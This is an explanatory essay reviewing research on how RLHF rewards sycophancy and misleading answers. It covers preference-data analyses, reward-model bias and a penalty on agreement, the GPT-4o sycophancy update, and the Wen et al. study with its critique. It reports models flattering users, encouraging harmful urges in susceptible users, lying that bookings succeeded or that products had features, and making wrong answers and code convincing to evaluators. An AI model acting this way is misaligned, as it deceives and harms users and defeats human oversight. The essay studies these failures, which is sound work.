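In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater chose an answer when the other features were equal.

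Together, the features predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always first. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

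Optimization can enlarge an effect as small as 6 points. If raters prefer agreement to correction 56 percent of the time, a reward model will score agreement about 0.24 higher. By the formula for an ideally trained model, that difference multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.3 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 10.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy when they optimized against the preference model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling, which picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from up to 32 by an earlier Claude model, made feedback on a text depend more on whether the user liked the text. But it also made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, though both were already present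 when that stage began.

The same preference model chose less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth. So it could often identify the more truthful answer but didn't always favour it by default. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually persuasive answers.

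Sharma's analysis of the ratings did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so for hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records votes by people comparing two models' answers on a public website, and Community Alignment records choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored the answers on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

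| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, because the user was right in those cases. When the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the more challenging answer. This difference weakens the explanation that people always reward flattery, and a model's sycophancy could depend on whose ratings its developers use.

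A reward model might also learn to favour agreement from sound ratings. If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with them will usually be good, and the reward model may then favour agreement even when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three collections to test it.

Working conditions could also cause shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case collecting more ratings would not remove the error. They propose an audit to look for this but have not yet carried it out.

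### When a preference for agreement enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out which features of the ratings make a reward model favour agreement. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their measure, the mixed-pair bias, is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and the average covers all the mixed pairs that the starting model might produce. In the standard reward model, this logarithm is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the model fits the ratings exactly, B is therefore the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. When B is positive, weak optimization pressure increases sycophancy.

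Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose all corrections of the myth about bulls are equally good. Nine in ten agreeing answers tell the story about blood, and raters prefer these to a correction 60 percent of the time. The tenth also says that it's safe to walk up to a bull in a green coat, and raters prefer it to a correction only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of the mixed pairs. But the log odds are +0.41 for the story and −4.60 for the green coat, so B is −0.09. A near-unanimous rejection counts for much more than a mild preference because the reward model can fit it only with a large difference in scores.

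Even when B is negative, stronger pressure can increase agreement with the user. Suppose the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time. At β = 1, training nearly eliminates the advice about the green coat and makes the story about blood more likely, so total agreement rises to 25 percent. The direction changes at a β of only about 0.1. Raters' strong dislike of a few terrible answers can therefore hide their mild preference for a common falsehood.

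The link between B and the reward also assumes that a single score for each answer can explain all the ratings. Shapira and colleagues construct inconsistent preferences that no such scores can explain. In their example, B is about +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower than correction. For real systems, measuring the reward model's scores is safer than inferring them from the ratings.

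### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured such scores using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" It was similar across three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the larger models were no better at avoiding the problem.

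These figures only approximately measure bias towards false beliefs. The instructions to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contained no error. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so agreeing would be harmless. On the other 60 to 70 percent of prompts, the reward models generally scored corrections higher.

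To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher, then drew new answers from a different model, without the instructions to agree or correct. As N increased, best-of-N chose sycophantic answers more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the rest.

This result is partly built into the test, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It could still have failed to appear if the scores had depended on the style of the instructed answers rather than on agreement itself. One language model wrote the new answers for both groups of prompts, so its human prior alone can't explain why selection raised sycophancy in one group and lowered it in the other.

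Shapira and colleagues also found that the model became more sycophantic after further training with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with their theory, but a single before-and-after comparison does not show which part of the training caused the increase.

### A penalty on agreement

If the reward causes the increase, changing the reward should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would do so. On prompts containing a false belief, the new reward is

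r − λA

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. The penalty λ is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers and the corrections. In the example with the green coat, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1 at β = 1, so a penalty of 0.30 returns agreement to its starting rate of 20 percent.

The penalty applies equally to every agreeing answer, so training still favours the better corrections over the worse ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinarily trained one. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so they suggest using a single value for all prompts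 that contain a false belief.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. The roughly 400 training examples included some in which the user was right, so that the probe would not treat all agreement as sycophancy. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

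A language model commented on each of 300 poems three times, once when the user gave no opinion, once when the user said they liked the poem and once when the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. With UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, this gap grew as N increased to 32, but with the penalty it shrank.

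Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so the difference between the two results must come from the reward. This is good evidence that a reward can select sycophantic responses from those a model already produces. But Papadatos and Freedman measured only how much the feedback followed the user's opinion, and left any harm to other aspects of performance for later research.

In their tests with a second reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-N reduced the gap even without the penalty. Starling-RM was trained only on AI-generated preferences, so it may have avoided a human bias towards agreement. However, the AI system that generated those preferences also tended towards sycophancy, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the bias. The two reward models differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show whether the sycophancy came from human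 raters' errors.

A penalty also depends on detecting sycophancy reliably, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support a falsehood by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes, and Ngo and colleagues had the same doubt about penalties in general.

### Copies of one model under different judges

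Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a version of the cleaner test described earlier, in which two copies of the same model learn from raters with different beliefs. The raters were AI systems following written grading guides. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, one guide favoured the value and another favoured its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the guides from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but the guide favouring social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

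Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one for each guide, on the same prompts. They tested each copy for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a user when the situation called for it. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained with the guide favouring the value did this more often than its twin. These copies averaged 39.9 percent and their twins 36.9 percent, while a copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9 percent. The average difference between twins grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 percentage points after 1,000.

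Human text can't explain the difference, since all the copies started out identical. But someone who thinks sycophancy is mostly inherited from that text could reasonably call 40 and 37 percent about equal. Most of the inappropriate agreement remained even when the judge favoured the opposite of supportiveness. The experiment shows that the reward affects sycophancy, but explains only a little of it in this small model.

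The selection of values also limits the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these 20 because an initial screening suggested that judges who favoured them would reward sycophancy. With another 20 values chosen at random, the differences between twins went in both directions. Rewarding a pleasant quality won't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, so the wording of the grading guide matters.

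### Models that learn which users to flatter

Training had a much larger effect in experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method that learns from ratings of single answers, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, in four settings:

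- In conversations resembling therapy, users described harmful urges and rewarded encouragement to act on them.
- In political conversations, they rewarded agreement with their views.
- When asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, they gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- When booking a trip, they gave poor ratings if the assistant admitted that the booking had failed.

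Before training, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already tended to agree with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also identify susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them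 gullible.

We would expect this pattern from Ngo's and Cotra's argument about models that know their raters, and the model learned the strategy in training without anyone describing it. Paid raters are probably harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge a particular answer.

The form of the exploit again changed with the reward. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter could detect less easily than a lie. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

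Mixing ordinary safety data into training improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but it did not help much in the therapy setting, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, training did not change these scores. A model can therefore have a low average score for sycophancy and still show serious misbehaviour towards a small group of people.

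Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and designed their ratings to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that one setting, in which trying something harmful usually turns out well, is unrealistic. The results therefore don't show how often real people reward bad advice, only that training can find and strengthen behaviour that the starting model rarely displayed. Sampling more answers from the model before training might have shown how rare that behaviour was. Similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters suggest that the effect was not specific to Llama.

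Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before answering. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This gives little support to the idea that the model was consciously pursuing a rating, although written reasoning can be inaccurate and so does not establish what caused the answers.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

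The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

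OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Some expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

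OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI put their approval ahead of its testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had learned from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

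OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

The timing supports the idea that a change in the reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI was better placed than outsiders to know what had changed, but it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Memory may have contributed in some conversations, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short description of the user, placed just before a question, raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. A model can therefore become more sycophantic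 in use without any change to its reward.

The case is clearer evidence of how approval can mislead developers. The A/B tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether people liked the answers, so they were poorly suited to detecting answers that people liked for bad reasons.

### Whether a liked answer can be an exploit

One could object that the users in OpenAI's A/B tests were expressing a preference. If people enjoy agreement, a reward that favours it may be accurate, and a model that agrees with them is doing what it should. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish a faulty automatic checker that passes a wrong answer from a reward model that favours agreement, which may have correctly learned what raters prefer. They therefore describe sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling.

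However, a reward can measure something accurately, as the score in CoastRunners did, and still be the wrong thing to optimize. Thumbs-up ratings may likewise correctly record what users enjoy. Such a reward is flawed because it differs from what its designers intended.

By this standard, the reward for GPT-4o was flawed, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If a company wanted only to keep people talking, flattery that kept them talking would not be specification gaming, however harmful it was. The designers' aim must also be clear independently of the ratings, because otherwise they could call any popular answer a success or any embarrassing one an exploit.

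Raters' own judgment is a second standard. A person who rewards the story about blood probably does so because they think it is true, and would change the rating after learning how cattle see colour. The evaluators of the robot hand would also have withdrawn their approval if they had seen it from the side. Papadatos and Freedman similarly say that people may prefer individual answers that agree with them without wanting a sycophantic assistant.

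Some of the evidence shows this kind of error. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers, who had no internet access, to choose between persuasive false answers and helpful corrections. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false answers did not flatter them. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Difficulty in recognizing the truth can explain this more easily than a liking for flattery can.

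Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to test how much raters' own beliefs matter. If people reward answers that match what they already think, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the prediction, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the overall preference for agreement is larger in hh-rlhf.

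Raters would keep other preferences even if they were better informed. Someone sharing a first poem may want encouragement, know that the praise is generous and still be glad of it a year later, so it would be wrong to call that person's rating an error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. If the developers wanted the model to give honest criticism, generous praise would still be specification gaming. But it would be more like the boat's circling than the hand's false grasp, because nobody misjudged what they were approving.

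One practical standard, used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is to judge whether the user's claim warrants agreement before judging the answer. Their AI grader matched the majority human label on 92 percent of 299 examples. Evidence can settle how an answer should have responded to a false factual claim, but when the claim is about a friendship or a moral choice, the label depends partly on the annotators' own values. Frequent agreement with users on political opinions or personal advice is therefore weaker evidence of a flawed reward than a preference for answers that raters would reject if they knew the facts.

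## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead

Raters sometimes approve a false answer because they already believed it. In misleading persuasion, the answer itself convinces the rater, so a model trained on approval might learn to make its mistakes look right. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this and found that human evaluators accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF than before it, though other researchers have since found serious faults in how the models were trained.

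### Three rewards and two tasks

The experiment distinguishes three rewards: whether an answer is correct (the true reward), whether a person with limited time approves it (the human reward), and the automatic score used in training (the training reward). A model can raise the training reward without becoming more correct. Doing so might not raise the human reward, because the model doesn't train directly on people's judgments. Wen and colleagues expected it to, reasoning that people and the training reward share many weaknesses.

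The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems that average 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two runs, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other using a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

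No large collection of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers first watched how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. To imitate this, the researchers set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Results on the full set of tests had a lower correlation with those judgments (0.49), which suggests that people were checking for something other than correctness.

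To measure the human reward, 35 people judged the reading answers and 10 computing students judged the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged 250 problems. The raters didn't know which answers came from the trained model, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 students but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply accepted the model's arguments. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical ones.

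### Approval rose and correctness did not

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a great deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
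| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same problems. An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin. Part of the error comes from the scoring, which treated "unsure" as a rejection and so counted an unsure evaluator as mistaken whenever the answer was right. The same rule applied before training, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase.

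Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes about the trained model than about the starting one, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the reading task, more people were completely certain that a wrong answer was right when it came from the trained model.

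### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but it did so better afterward. Evaluators often dismissed what the starting model made up as irrelevant or nonsensical, and in one case it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued for a single answer throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler. It also quoted more effectively. Asked about the Belphins, the robots in a science-fiction story, both versions wrongly said that they were aliens and quoted the text as support. The evaluator said that the starting model's quotation didn't support its answer, but that the trained model had provided "the evidence needed".

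We'd expect roughly this result if models learn the exploit from human text and the reward then reinforces it. The model could already bluff, as people do in writing, and RLHF made its bluffing more effective. The result is evidence against the idea that models mislead people about as much before training on approval as after it.

The programs are harder to interpret. One incorrect program by the trained model passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests but every test that the evaluator wrote. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

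Wen and colleagues describe these as ways the model learned to mislead people. But the training reward depended only on whether the code passed two tests, not on whether anyone could read it, so it can't have favoured obscure code for confusing people. The obscurity was more likely a side effect. Passing the evaluators' tests is easier to explain, because a model trained to pass easy tests will tend to pass other easy tests. The model still misled the evaluators, much as the robot hand misled its evaluators without having any concept of a viewer.

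In a control run, the same starting models trained on the true reward, which the reading model earned only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The programming students' confidence also came to match their accuracy more closely.

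This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference, because the starting models were the same, but for the reading task it doesn't show which part of the reward mattered. The control reward did not depend on the argument, so nothing trained the model to argue well, and evaluators often found that model's explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A reward that improved arguments for right answers might also have made arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

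### Earlier cases and the question of intent

Wen and colleagues sort earlier research by whether the misbehaviour was unintended and whether it misled human evaluators. They count misbehaviour as unintended only if no reward, training data or prompt deliberately steered the model towards it.

The boat's behavior in the race was unintended but misled nobody. The same group includes two language models. Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained one to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, and some of the summaries were barely readable. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained the other on votes from a question-and-answer site, and it produced longer answers of lower quality. This grouping supports the view that gaming by language models is the same failure as gaming by older agents, since the two models differ from the boat mainly in the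 kind of system being trained.

In the other group, researchers set out to produce the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. The human experiment by Sharma and colleagues also belongs in this group, because they prompted the model to deceive people.

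Wen and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic evidence that "standard, innocuous practices" can produce behaviour that is both misleading and unintended. If they are right, a developer who follows the usual training methods could get a misleading model without meaning to. The study would support a narrower conclusion if its training methods were unusual in ways that encouraged bluffing.

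### The shortened stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's training setup was unusual. They object to using the experiment as evidence about standard RLHF with paid annotators. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can reward misleading people, which Carroll had helped to show in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. They posted the critique online in December 2025, and it later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track.

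They had planned to build on Wen's code. When they ran it, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5 percent of the time, which its developers had not noticed.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to truncated stories. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 accepts 4,096. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that the shortened one lacked information needed to settle the answer in 88.6 percent of training examples and 86.4 percent of validation examples. Its judgments are probably reliable enough for this purpose, since it answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when given the full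 story.

The reward model had less information, because it received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, and none of the story. It could assess whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether the story supported it. The paper's text doesn't discuss this. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but a reader could easily miss the point because the table also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it.

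In most cases, then, neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answer was right. Guessing an answer and inventing support for it was almost the only way to raise the reward. The model seems to have had some room to improve, since its accuracy rose in the control run, which rewarded correctness and presumably used the same shortened stories. Still, honesty earned unusually little reward in this setup.

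### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. The model now had to give its reasoning before its answer, instead of choosing an answer and then defending it. In the new prompts, they also described an automatic check that would mark any quotation that didn't match the story, and told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations.

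After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent. The critics define gaming as reward rising while accuracy falls. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so by that definition the gaming had disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts on the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the model needed the full story to do well, but the gaming didn't come back. The cuts and the blind reward model therefore can't explain the gaming by themselves, although the critics attribute it entirely to those faults in their summary. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

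The critics define gaming more narrowly than what Wen and colleagues measured. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50 percent, the critics' test detects no gaming, even though the model's wrong answers may have become much more convincing. This happened in Wen's study, where evaluators' approval rose while correctness barely changed. Checking whether it also happened in the new runs would require human judgments, and the critics didn't repeat the human study.

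The successful repair has the same gap, because nobody measured how convincing the model's remaining wrong answers were. At 72 percent accuracy, it still gives 28 wrong answers in a hundred. If people accepted 70 percent of these, as they did with Wen's trained model, they would accept about 20. Before training, with 51 wrong answers in a hundred and an acceptance rate of 47 percent, they would have accepted about 24. Training could therefore make each mistake more persuasive and still leave people with fewer false beliefs overall.

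The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that part of the experiment. The programming result is still the stronger half of the original evidence. However, the researchers wrote the reward rule themselves and based it on only the two easiest tests, which a developer with the full set would have had no reason to do.

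### The reply

Wen's team answered in a section of the critique's online version. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They write that they designed the reward models' flaws but not the deception of people, which they didn't train or prompt the models to carry out and which no reward explicitly favoured. They argue that a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since every reward model that learns from human preferences is hackable to some extent.

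They defend the blind reward model as a realistic picture of supervision, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document, and because earlier experiments on supervising AI systems also gave judges less information than the model they were judging. They say that popular training software commonly shortens text the way their stories were shortened, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything better. They conclude that intent is a matter of degree, and they still describe the behaviour as unintended.

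The defence of the reward model is partly right, because raters do judge answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their judgments would have the same limitation. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. Wen's own evaluators had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

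The defence of the shortened stories is weaker. A developer who wants correct answers about a document has good reason to let the model read all of it. Some developers may mistakenly cut the text, but doing so isn't part of RLHF, and the paper didn't report that the stories had been shortened.

### What survives for the comparison with classical gaming

A better score should have stopped the boat from circling, and better rewards had a similar effect in the reading task. Training the same starting model on a true reward produced far less misleading persuasion than training it on a flawed one. With a newer model and a better-informed reward, the gaming disappeared. If models misled people only because they learned to from human text, neither change in reward should have made so much difference. The second result is weaker evidence because several other things changed along with the reward.

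As with the robot hand, appearing to succeed was easier than succeeding. On most of Wen's reading questions, the model could give an answer that sounded right but couldn't give a correct one. An exploit has its greatest advantage under these conditions, regardless of what the agent has read.

The case that standard RLHF creates such conditions is now weaker. When the model could read the story and the reward model could check it, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly. The danger would then come from questions that are too hard for the model or whose answers raters can't check. This experiment can't measure how often those questions arise in a company's training.

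### Newer tests with people

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of the missing story. Their chatbot advises shoppers and can see a full table of facts about each product, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The shopper can't see the table and has to ask. The model can therefore always tell the truth, and the study tests whether training rewards it for doing so.

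The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on different kinds of preference. For one copy, the rater compared conversations as soon as the shopper had made a decision. For the other, the rater first learned how the purchase turned out. Another language model played both shopper and rater during training. Afterwards, 200 people each tried one of the two chatbots. They rated the conversation, learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the conversation again and chose whether to return the product.

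| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The true value is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a product that does, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The first chatbot's negative average means people would have done better to ignore it and buy nothing. But the two chatbots' initial ratings were almost the same, so immediate approval didn't show which one was misleading people.

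In one example, no product had 8K resolution, but a model trained on immediate ratings said that two did. A model trained on later ratings said that none did. Both started from the same model and differed in when the ratings came, so human text can't explain the difference. Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and that the chatbot can change this expectation by lying but can't change the outcome in the same way. Even an imperfect simulation of the outcome should help, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

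This is better evidence than the original reading task that a flawed reward can favor lies from a model that could have told the truth. But participants in the human study didn't try the model from before this training, so the evidence that honesty declined during training comes from simulated shoppers. The chatbots were also trained without human ratings. And since shoppers couldn't check the products' features before deciding, the setup is closer to training on user satisfaction than to training on ratings from annotators who can look things up.

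*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model's language when it compared the model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of the model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In the shopping task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These counts of misleading language don't show how many people the model misled.

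*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested two methods on chatbots that discussed politics, with different results. Using a reward model to make the chatbots more persuasive shifted people's attitudes by a further 2.3 points but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning of the same chatbots improved accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The researchers intended the reward model to increase persuasion, but not to reduce accuracy.

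In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found no such gain from preference training. They fine-tuned a small model on conspiracy texts, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which the preferred one had changed more minds. The 835 participants read texts on ten political issues. Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased the shift in their attitudes by a modest 0.30 standard deviations, but preference training added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

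That is a reason to doubt that every form of preference training makes models more persuasive, but it doesn't contradict the shopping result. The preference pairs came from the same data as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them, and the method used a fixed set of arguments without sampling new ones. Dalmiere and colleagues also point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Most importantly, they measured opinions on matters such as statehood for Puerto Rico, where changing one's mind isn't a mistake.

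### Whether developers would notice

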